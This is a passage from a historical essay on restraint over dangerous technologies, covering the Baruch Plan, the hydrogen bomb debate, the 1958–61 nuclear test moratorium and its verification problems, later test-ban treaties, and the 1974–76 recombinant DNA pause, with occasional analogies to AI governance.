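Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and insisted on changes. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that they were there "to make a choice between the quick and the dead", as quoted by Williams (2005), and set out what became known as the Baruch Plan.

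Baruch's main addition was a system of penalties. Countries that broke the agreement would face swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council could not veto it. Baruch thought a violator might have a bomb within three months to a year, which left no time for debate. Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues had unanimously opposed the idea. Critics such as the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power started building bombs, the others could go to war with it whether or not the Security Council approved. The American position was also awkward because the United States had insisted on a veto when it helped write the UN Charter.

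Baruch also gave private companies a larger role in mining and refining. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the order of steps another important change, because the plan began with a survey of uranium and thorium that would expose Soviet resources before the United States had given up anything comparable. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could take the information and then abandon the process. But Wu shows that the consultants had already put a survey of raw materials first and left the fate of the American bombs for later.

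Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal for a treaty that would ban atomic weapons, which only the United States had, and require their destruction within three months. A system of control would follow.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work | An international authority owns and runs it | The authority owns or manages it, but private firms have a larger role in mining and refining | States keep it and promise not to make weapons |
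| First step | A survey of raw materials | A survey of raw materials | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up at a late stage, with no date | Given up once safeguards work, with no date | Destroyed within three months |
| Response to a violation | Other countries decide for themselves | Penalties that no country can veto | Punishment under each country's own laws, with the veto intact |

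At the end of December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for a report based largely on the American proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. No plan could work without Soviet participation, so the vote achieved very little, and Baruch resigned. In 1947 Soviet negotiators offered periodic inspections of declared plants, but they refused to accept permanently stationed inspectors and said almost nothing about secret plants. The commission reported a deadlock in May 1948. Talks continued until November 1949, mainly because the UN General Assembly insisted.

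### Why the plan failed

Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, blamed the American terms while the talks were still going on. He said the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its progress on a bomb and the secrecy of its uranium supplies. The Baruch Plan would have made it reveal both while the Americans kept their bombs, factories and aircraft. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They infer that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals.

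Softer terms would have removed some Soviet objections, but there is little evidence that they would have produced an agreement. In July 1946 Gromyko said that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". Those parts included international ownership, which came from the consultants, not Baruch. Under the original report's plan, foreign staff would also have run mines and reactors in the Soviet Union, and Stalin opposed even a foreign inspection mission.

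After Hiroshima, Stalin committed the Soviet Union to building a bomb, and historians generally doubt that he would have stopped for any agreement. Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have abandoned the bomb. He was speaking forty years later, but the Soviet project did continue throughout the talks, and it tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The United States also kept building bombs, and its stockpile grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. Many officials thought they had plenty of time. Groves estimated that the Soviets would need 20 years to build a bomb, while Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard, estimated three or four. Bush and Conant were right, but a government that expected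 a long monopoly had less reason to make concessions to get an agreement.

Even two sincere governments would have struggled with the sequence of steps. Suppose that a completed agreement is worth 10 to the Soviet Union, but that it loses 20 if it reveals its mines and plants and the Americans then back out. Taking the first step is worthwhile only if it thinks the probability that the Americans will finish the process is above two-thirds. The United States would have faced the same calculation under Gromyko's plan, since it would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had agreed on inspections. Smaller steps lower the required probability, which falls to one-third if the first step puts only 5 at risk. A country can scrap its bombs a few at a time, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a plant's location.

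The Soviet Union had reason to worry about revealing its plants. Several American generals favoured attacking it before it had a bomb, and in 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore see this as a severe case of the conflict between inspection and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

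Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to make the plan fail. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as military parity between the United States and the Soviet Union or a more accommodating successor to Stalin. Stalin's decision was probably enough to prevent an agreement in this case, but the sequencing problem matters more widely because it can arise whenever only one side has the technology, even if both want a deal.

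### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly and raised the question of whether to build a much larger weapon, the hydrogen bomb. It uses a fission bomb to heat forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse, and designers can increase its power by adding fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a single bomb could destroy an area of 100 square miles or more.

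The commission sought advice from its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers that the 1946 Act had established. Oppenheimer chaired the panel's meeting on 29 and 30 October, which one of the nine members missed because he was abroad. The General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Nobody yet had a workable design, although the members thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The programme would also compete with fission bombs for resources, since a reactor making tritium, a form of hydrogen for the new bomb, would make less plutonium. The committee recommended producing more fission weapons instead, including some for use on the battlefield.

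The members differed over how permanent and how conditional the restraint should be, and they explained their views in two annexes. Conant drafted the majority annex, which Oppenheimer and four others signed. The signatories argued that using the weapon would mean deciding "to slaughter a vast number of civilians", according to an extract that Milestone Documents published from the *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. They wanted the United States to set an example by holding back. They wrote that a hydrogen bomb should never be produced, but also that the world would be better off without a demonstration that it could work "until the present climate of world opinion changes". The last phrase suggests a condition for lifting the restraint, though one that would be hard to check.

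This ambiguity caused trouble for Oppenheimer at a security hearing in 1954, reported in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. He said that the committee's opposition had not been unqualified and permanent. When a lawyer reminded him of the word "never", he conceded that the annex had opposed the programme itself, not only a crash programme.

Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who had disagreed about secrecy in 1939, wrote the minority annex together. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, and could retaliate with its fission bombs. Their proposal did not require access to Soviet laboratories, a major obstacle in the earlier talks, but it could not have revealed secret research before a test. Fermi later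 testified that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born", according to the hearing transcript edited by Polenberg, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002).

The main argument for building the hydrogen bomb was that the Soviets would do so whatever the Americans did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it would be intolerable for only the Soviet Union to have the weapon. Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, told Truman that moral arguments were unlikely to dissuade a government of atheists. Supporters also argued that only research could show whether the weapon was possible. The committee answered that a large stock of fission bombs would deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb. In the terms of the earlier examples, Strauss thought the two countries were in a prisoner's dilemma, while Fermi and Rabi hoped they were in a trust game.

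Three of the five commissioners opposed going ahead with the hydrogen bomb, but the commission told Truman in a report, reprinted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that it could not settle the question itself. Truman turned to a committee of three: Acheson, now Secretary of State; Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense; and Lilienthal, now chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. They met him for only a few minutes on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal explained his doubts, Truman asked whether the Soviets could build the bomb, and his advisers said they could. That day Truman announced that work on all forms of atomic weapons would continue, including the hydrogen bomb. In March he approved preparations for large-scale production.

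The original design did not work, but Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in 1951. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of comparable design in November 1955. The physicist Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, later judged that the committee's advice was basically correct. He argued that the United States could have waited and relied on very large fission bombs until it knew what the Soviets were doing.

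Waiting might have been safe, but it probably would not have stopped the Soviet programme. Andrei Sakharov, who had worked on a Soviet hydrogen bomb since 1948, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. His account is strong evidence against the majority's hope of setting an example, but weaker evidence against York, whose argument does not require the Soviets to hold back.

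### Whether public ownership made restraint easier

State ownership removed one obstacle that had defeated Szilard in 1939, when a single laboratory could ruin his plan by refusing to go along with it. In 1950 no American company or university could lawfully build a hydrogen bomb on its own, so a presidential decision not to build one would have bound the whole country. The 1946 Act also created an official panel through which sceptical scientists could advise against a weapon, and the government heard their advice before it decided.

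But the same law made national defence the commission's paramount objective. It also created a committee of military officers who could take their disagreements with the commission to the service secretaries, and through them to the president. Public ownership prevented Americans from racing one another, but it gave the United States no control over Soviet laboratories. Once the Soviet Union had a bomb, the president, who had the power to stop the American work, was also responsible for keeping up with a military rival.

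Secrecy made it harder to challenge the decision. A senator revealed on television in November 1949 that the government was considering a much more powerful bomb, and newspapers soon reported it, but the General Advisory Committee's arguments stayed secret until 1974. It is unclear whether an open debate would have favoured restraint. Wu notes that Americans were less likely to support international control in polls that mentioned "bomb secrets", and the Soviet test had given them a new reason to be afraid.

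The monopoly also gave the government unusual power over its critics. At the end of the 1954 hearing, it refused to restore Oppenheimer's access to secret information, so he could no longer read official papers on nuclear weapons. His opposition to the hydrogen bomb was part of the case against him. Because the government was the only American employer in nuclear weapons, a scientist who fell out with it could not move to a competitor, as he might have done after falling out with a private company.

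Two years before that hearing, Oppenheimer and Bush had served on a government panel that suggested postponing the first hydrogen test while the United States sought an agreement with the Soviet Union not to conduct such tests. The suggestion was secret, and the test went ahead on schedule.

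## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

After the talks on international control collapsed, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union went on building nuclear weapons. But in November 1958 all three stopped testing them for almost three years. Each government announced its own suspension, on terms the others had not accepted, and they signed no agreement.

### Why the testing stopped

In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific with the force of 15 million tons of TNT. Radioactive dust, or fallout, drifted onto a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted that continued testing in the atmosphere would cause more deaths from cancer, while Edward Teller argued that smoking shortened lives far more than fallout did. Richards and Zavales (1996), in their history of the early negotiations,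 *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, write that fallout was the first reason people gave for a test ban. State Department records show that in July 1958 Teller and an atomic energy commissioner, Willard Libby, who both wanted to keep testing, feared that public opinion would force a complete halt. They suggested capping fallout or allowing only underground tests.

The governments also had military reasons to stop for a while. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would end its tests if the Americans and British ended theirs. It had finished an unusually intense series of tests nine days earlier. The United States was about to begin its own series, and went ahead with it. In April a panel under Hans Bethe advised President Eisenhower that further testing by both countries would quickly erode the American lead. His science advisers favoured a halt as soon as possible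 after that year's tests.

On 22 August 1958, Eisenhower offered to suspend US nuclear tests for one year from the start of negotiations on 31 October (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the date but ridiculed the offer, saying that a year was "precisely the time required" to prepare the next series of tests (reproduced in *Letter dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*, Arkadev, 1958). His objection was reasonable, because a pause no longer than the usual gap between test series prevents very little. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all hurried through more tests before the talks opened.

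| Government | Last test | Terms in 1958 | Later terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 3 November 1958 | A halt from March, void if others kept testing | From August 1959, no tests unless the Western powers resumed |
| United States | 30 October 1958 | One year from 31 October, unless the Soviet Union tested; renewable each year if inspections worked and disarmament progressed | Extended to the end of 1959, then free to resume after giving notice |
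| Britain | September 1958 | One year, if the Soviet Union did the same | From July 1959, no tests while useful talks continued |

The Soviet Union had resumed testing in September and carried out its last tests after the talks had begun. Its *Letter dated 31 October 1958 from the Permanent Representative* (Sobolev, 1958) claimed the right to match every American and British test since March. Eisenhower replied on 7 November, in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), that the Soviet tests had released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off testing "for the time being". Britain also held off, and the Soviet tests stopped. The moratorium would have collapsed within a week if the Western suspensions had ended automatically at the first violation.

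### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Scientists from both sides had met in Geneva that summer to work out how to police a ban. They agreed that instruments could detect quite small explosions in the air from their sound, radio signals and radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion releases no debris, so distant stations can detect it only from the shaking of the ground. Thousands of earthquakes each year are as strong as a small nuclear test.

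The experts knew of one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave to arrive should move the ground up at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations. To use this test, analysts needed a clear first movement at five or more stations. They also had to trust the people running the stations, because swapping a few wires would reverse the recording.

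The number of stations therefore depended on the smallest explosion the network had to identify. The Western delegation calculated that identifying most explosions of one kiloton, equal to 1,000 tons of TNT, would take about 650 stations. The Soviet delegation proposed about 100. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article for American intelligence officers, they compromised by raising the threshold to five kilotons. The agreed system had 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. It would identify 90 percent of events at five kilotons or above but only a small share at one kiloton. The experts estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would still look like five-kiloton explosions.

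They based these figures on a single fully contained underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test of 1957. In October 1958 the United States carried out eight more underground tests, two of which produced useful seismic records. On 5 January 1959 American negotiators told the Soviet side that the agreed network would work reliably only above 20 kilotons, not five. The Soviet negotiators refused to consider the new data, at first objecting only that the Americans had used a different type of seismometer.

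A second American finding worried supporters of a ban even more. Albert Latter, a physicist at the Rand Corporation, calculated that a country could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a very large underground cavity. The pressure on the cavity walls would be low enough that the rock would only flex, rather than being crushed as it is in a tight hole, so much less energy would escape as seismic waves. Latter thought this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton bomb would look like a one-kiloton bomb. A government panel thought a factor of ten more likely. Soviet scientists eventually conceded that the theory was sound, but their government asked why anyone who wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it.

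Much of this pessimism turned out to be wrong. In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists put the number at about zero. They had found a better method, which compares waves that travel through the Earth's interior with waves that spread along its surface. When the interior waves are equally strong, an earthquake's surface waves are more than six times as large as an explosion's. Muffling explosions also proved hard. A project to test it planned to build a cavity for an explosion of just a tenth of a kiloton at a cost of $3.2 million, but by 1965 it had spent more than that and had not started digging.

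The conversion from seismic magnitude to explosive yield was also wrong. In 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. American experts related magnitude *m* to yield *Y* in kilotons by *m* = 3.9 + ⅔ log *Y*, which put the limit at about 19 kilotons. The rock at the main Soviet test site transmits seismic waves much better, and later measurements there gave *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*. The limit would therefore have banned tests above about 2.5 kilotons at that site, making the proposal far stricter on the Soviet Union than either side realised.

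Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a ban to the standard the United States had demanded in 1963, and that the Geneva network would have done about ten times better. Negotiators could not have known this in 1959, but they treated an early estimate, based on two or three explosions, as a lasting limit on what verification could achieve.

### The quarrel over inspections

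Seismometers would leave some events unexplained, so the Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites. A team might have to search 40 to 80 square miles for fresh tunnels or signs of recent activity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*. To prove a violation, it might then have to drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. Scoville thought inspections were essential even for large explosions, since a government could always say there had been an earthquake.

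Soviet leaders saw the inspectors as potential spies. The fear had some basis, since the United States was already flying spy planes over Soviet territory and lost one there in May 1960. The West wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections automatically, while the Soviet Union wanted a veto over each one. In February 1960 the Americans offered a quota instead, covering about 30 percent of unidentified events, or roughly 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union offered three visits a year. Under the American quota, if inspectors chose events at random, a single concealed test would have a 30 percent chance of being inspected, and a series of three would have a 66 percent chance of at least one inspection (1 − 0.7³).

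The gap later narrowed but did not close. Better data had cut the American estimate of unidentified events in the Soviet Union above magnitude 4.75 to between 10 and 15 a year by August 1962. Three visits would have covered 20 to 30 percent of them, close to the share the Americans had thought sufficient in 1960. But by August 1962 the United States wanted to ban underground tests of every size, which left many more small earthquakes to explain. It asked for eight to ten visits, and Khrushchev would not accept more than three.

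### How the moratorium ended

In 1959, Eisenhower extended the American suspension of testing by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, Time reported. On 29 December, in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), he announced that the moratorium would lapse at the end of the year. He said the United States would be "free to resume" testing but would give notice first, and that it would continue weapons research in the laboratory. The United States did not test again until 20 months after the moratorium lapsed.

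France had never joined the moratorium. It exploded its first atomic bomb in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960, and two more before the end of the year. Joliot had warned in 1939 that a secrecy pact would have to include every laboratory capable of the work, and the moratorium was similarly weakened by leaving out a country that could test. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atom Tests* reported that the Soviet Union had promised in August 1959 not to test unless "the Western Powers" did. Soviet negotiators could now say that a Western power had done so, and they accused the Americans of letting France do NATO's research.

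On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union began a series of 45 nuclear explosions in 65 days, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons. The Soviet government cited Berlin and the French tests, but a series on this scale takes months to prepare. Scoville told American officials that the logistics had probably begun that spring and that design work had continued since 1958, according to a record in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. The State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) records that American intelligence analysts thought missile defence was the most urgent technical motive. The preparations did not break the moratorium, which covered only explosions.

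The United States exploded a small device underground on 15 September, but it took until late April 1962 to resume atmospheric testing. It had dismantled most of its test facilities, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), an official history. Officials had not even let the weapons laboratories buy cable, in case the purchase looked like preparation to break the moratorium. William Ogle, who directed the science for the Pacific tests, told TIME that his team was doing in four months what normally took two years.

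In an address released as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), President Kennedy said the United States would "never" again offer a moratorium without inspections, because a free society could not keep its best scientists waiting for an experiment that might not happen. But inspections of suspicious earthquakes would not have revealed preparations for a test. The Soviet tests also did less damage than the anger over them suggested, since Kennedy acknowledged that they had not by themselves given Moscow nuclear superiority. The stronger lesson is that a country observing a moratorium needs to stay ready to resume. In Gan's model of an AI pause, the threat to resume work deters cheating only if a country can carry it out quickly, and the United States had let much of that ability lapse.

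### The 1963 treaty

The three governments tested more weapons in 1962 than in any other year. Radioactive iodine rose high enough that some scientists recommended protecting milk supplies. The Cuban missile crisis that October made both superpowers more willing to compromise, but further talks failed to settle the number of inspections. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for the first time did not ask for an underground moratorium as well. Negotiators in Moscow finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days.

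The treaty does not provide for inspections. Each government relied on its own aircraft, seismometers and other instruments, which could detect explosions in the air or the oceans from outside the other's territory. By leaving out underground tests, the negotiators avoided the question of inspections, which they had failed to settle since 1958. The treaty also banned tests in outer space, although an American panel had warned in 1962 that these would be hard to detect, so ease of detection does not explain every choice the negotiators made.

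Underground testing also suited both militaries. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the United States keep an extensive underground programme, modern laboratories and the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly. Kennedy agreed, although he had said a year earlier that keeping laboratories on standby was impossible. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which had been the main reason for public protest. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week.

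### A ban without inspections

Governments went further with biological weapons and agreed to a complete ban, although they could not check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972 and in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. It has no inspectors, but a country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

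The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation set up in the early 1970s. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments could not prove otherwise. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that Russia had inherited an illegal programme.

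Distant instruments can detect a nuclear explosion, but a tank growing anthrax looks much like one growing bacteria for a vaccine. Without inspections, Soviet scientists could also believe that the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later said he had believed this until he toured former American weapons sites in 1991. Inspections might have removed one justification for the Soviet programme, but there is no good evidence that they would have ended it.

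### Nuclear testing since 1996

The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, after negotiators in Geneva had failed to reach the unanimity their rules required, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) explains. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

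The treaty is still not in force because nine more countries must ratify it. They include the United States and China, which have never ratified it, and Russia, which ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring network already operates, with 170 seismic stations, about the number of posts the Geneva experts proposed, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect. Restraint on testing therefore depends mainly on national decisions and remote monitoring, as it did during the moratorium.

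On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and that some listeners thought Trump was talking about missiles. Russia also threatened to resume testing, and both Russia and China denied Trump's claim that they were already testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). *Experts* (Losey, 2025) cites specialists who warned that American tests would lead other countries to test and help them catch up, much the same argument that Bethe's panel had made in 1958.

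Early in 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The seismic records are inconclusive, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), remarks by the head of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the test ban treaty. As of October 2026, no country had openly resumed testing. The association wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their former test sites. Some governments dismissed that idea as premature when campaigners proposed it in 2005.

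## The pause on recombinant DNA research, 1974–1976

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that joined the DNA of different organisms. They could not enforce the request, but other biologists appear to have complied. Seven months later, the work resumed under safety rules that scientists had drafted themselves. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) reports that experts widely regard the pause as a success, and likens it to the pause in AI research called for in 2023.

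### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Restriction enzymes are proteins that cut DNA at particular sequences. In 1972, a student in San Francisco isolated one of them, EcoRI, which leaves a short "sticky" overhang at each cut. Any two pieces of DNA cut with EcoRI have matching overhangs, so they can join even if they come from unrelated species. The joined molecule is recombinant DNA. To copy a piece of foreign DNA, a researcher can splice it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and duplicate, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The foreign DNA is then copied along with the plasmid as the bacterium multiplies.

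Most laboratories used the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, whose relatives live in the human intestine and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. The specific fear was that *E. coli* carrying genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, might escape from a laboratory, settle in people's intestines and spread a cause of cancer from person to person. Some evidence was reassuring, because SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccines and the several million people who received them showed no apparent change in cancer rates. But these people had not carried bacteria that kept copying the virus's genes.

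The experiment that started the dispute came from the laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. Yi (2025) traces it to Janet Mertz, a graduate student who began working on SV40 there in December 1970. As Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Mertz described the work at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg on 28 June 1971 to object, and later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Accounts differ on whether Berg himself had meant to put hybrid DNA into bacteria. He consulted colleagues, and that autumn he told his group to postpone that step.

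Berg's decision bound only his own laboratory. According to Time's *Doomsday*, other scientists later asked for plasmids to do the same kind of experiment, and Berg was "really shocked". Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had a similar problem with some hybrid viruses containing SV40 genes, which he was reluctant to share unless the recipients agreed to take precautions. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and director of Cold Spring Harbor, told Lewis there were ways to force him to hand them over. The NIH later required recipients to sign an agreement, but Fredrickson notes that a number of them did not comply.

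### The Berg letter

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, whose laboratory had isolated EcoRI, told the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids about his work with Stanley Cohen of Stanford. They had joined two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and *E. coli* had copied the combined plasmid. The method was far easier than Berg's. Two alarmed participants spoke to the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, who scheduled a discussion for the next morning. After about half an hour, those present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a study committee. Singer and Söll wrote a letter for them, which *Science* printed in September. It did not ask anyone to stop work.

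Baltimore (2022), one of the biologists who then took up the matter, recalls that the Academy responded slowly. It eventually turned to Berg, who met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. Berg remembered one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the experiments. They did so on 26 July in a letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). Cohen, Boyer and Watson also signed it.

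| Experiment | Request |
|---|---|
| Type 1: building plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins their strains lack, or that combine resistance to useful antibiotics in ways not found in nature | Defer |
| Type 2: joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself | Defer |
| Joining other animal DNA to plasmids or to viruses that infect bacteria | Weigh carefully before starting |

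All other recombinant DNA work could continue. Grace (2015) finds in *The Asilomar Conference* that the organisers kept the list of paused experiments short partly to make other scientists more likely to accept it. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since there were hardly any experimental data.

The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards "or until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread". Work could therefore resume without proof that it was harmless, if laboratories could contain it. The signatories did not say who would judge whether the condition had been met, but they asked for an international meeting early in 1975 to discuss the hazards. They also asked the NIH to set up a committee to test the risks and write guidelines. The physicists who tried to delay publication in 1939 had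 arranged neither a meeting nor a committee, so Joliot had no date by which the restraint would be reviewed.

Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist in Alabama, responded with a 16-page memorandum promising to stop type 1 experiments he had already begun. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, was angrier because *Nature* had dropped a word when it reprinted the letter, making the letter appear to ban his long-standing research.

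Grace and Vermeer both report that every laboratory observed the pause, but both rely on later statements by Berg, and nobody inspected laboratories. Publication partly substituted for inspection. Academic biologists do experiments to publish them, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach to the people who reviewed their papers and grant applications. A breach was therefore likely to be detected, and the penalty was professional disapproval. This check could have missed a laboratory that wanted a weapon or a commercial product, because such a laboratory would not have needed to publish.

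### The meeting at Asilomar

About 150 molecular biologists met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg had chosen whom to invite, and about 60 came from outside the United States, including a Soviet delegation. The sixteen journalists present had promised not to file stories until the meeting ended.

A panel on plasmids presented a long scheme of restrictions, which many participants disliked. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, feared that the recommendations would become law. Anderson asked the panel's members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms capable of causing epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had little experience. Watson, who had signed the letter seven months earlier, now wanted to end the pause without the panel's restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed.

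Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, helped to break the deadlock by arguing for biological containment in addition to physical containment. Researchers had thought mainly about physical measures, such as safety cabinets and air filters. Biological containment meant using bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. Specialists in a virus that infects *E. coli* worked late that night and had drafted a safer design by morning. Biological containment gave the participants a way to meet the second half of the release condition even though they still knew little about the hazards.

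On the third evening a panel of lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained how courts might treat a laboratory whose organisms injured someone, and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up writing the rules. Grace reports that this frightened the scientists and encouraged them to agree on their own recommendations. The organisers spent the night drafting a statement.

Berg hoped to avoid a series of votes the next morning, partly because the organisers expected to lose. Brenner called for a show of hands on the proposition that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over", which passed overwhelmingly. Just before the noon deadline, Berg put the whole provisional statement to a vote. Only four or five people opposed it, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. The next day,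 the NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

### Matching containment to risk

The final version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk and matched each class to a level of containment. It admitted that the first risk estimates would be partly intuitive, and therefore called for rules that would start strict and change as researchers learned more.

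By Singer's account, the NIH committee took a year and a half to turn this into detailed guidelines, which the agency released on 23 June 1976. The Federal Register notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* describes them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines rated each kind of experiment on two scales, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains the levels.

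| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard practice for a microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating airborne droplets |
| P3 | Air pressure kept low throughout the laboratory, so that air leaks in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving, as for the most dangerous known germs |
| EK1 | K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
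| EK2 | A weakened K-12 strain, of which about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers have confirmed by feeding it to animals |

If the two kinds of barrier fail independently, their failure rates multiply. Suppose that laboratory procedures let one bacterium in a million escape, and that one in 100 million of those survives. On average, one bacterium would then survive outside for every 100 trillion grown. The amount grown also matters, because a dense culture can hold about a billion bacteria per millilitre. Spilling one millilitre of an EK2 strain would leave about ten survivors, and spilling ten litres would leave about 100,000. The scientists at Asilomar had deferred experiments with more than ten litres of culture if the product might be harmful.

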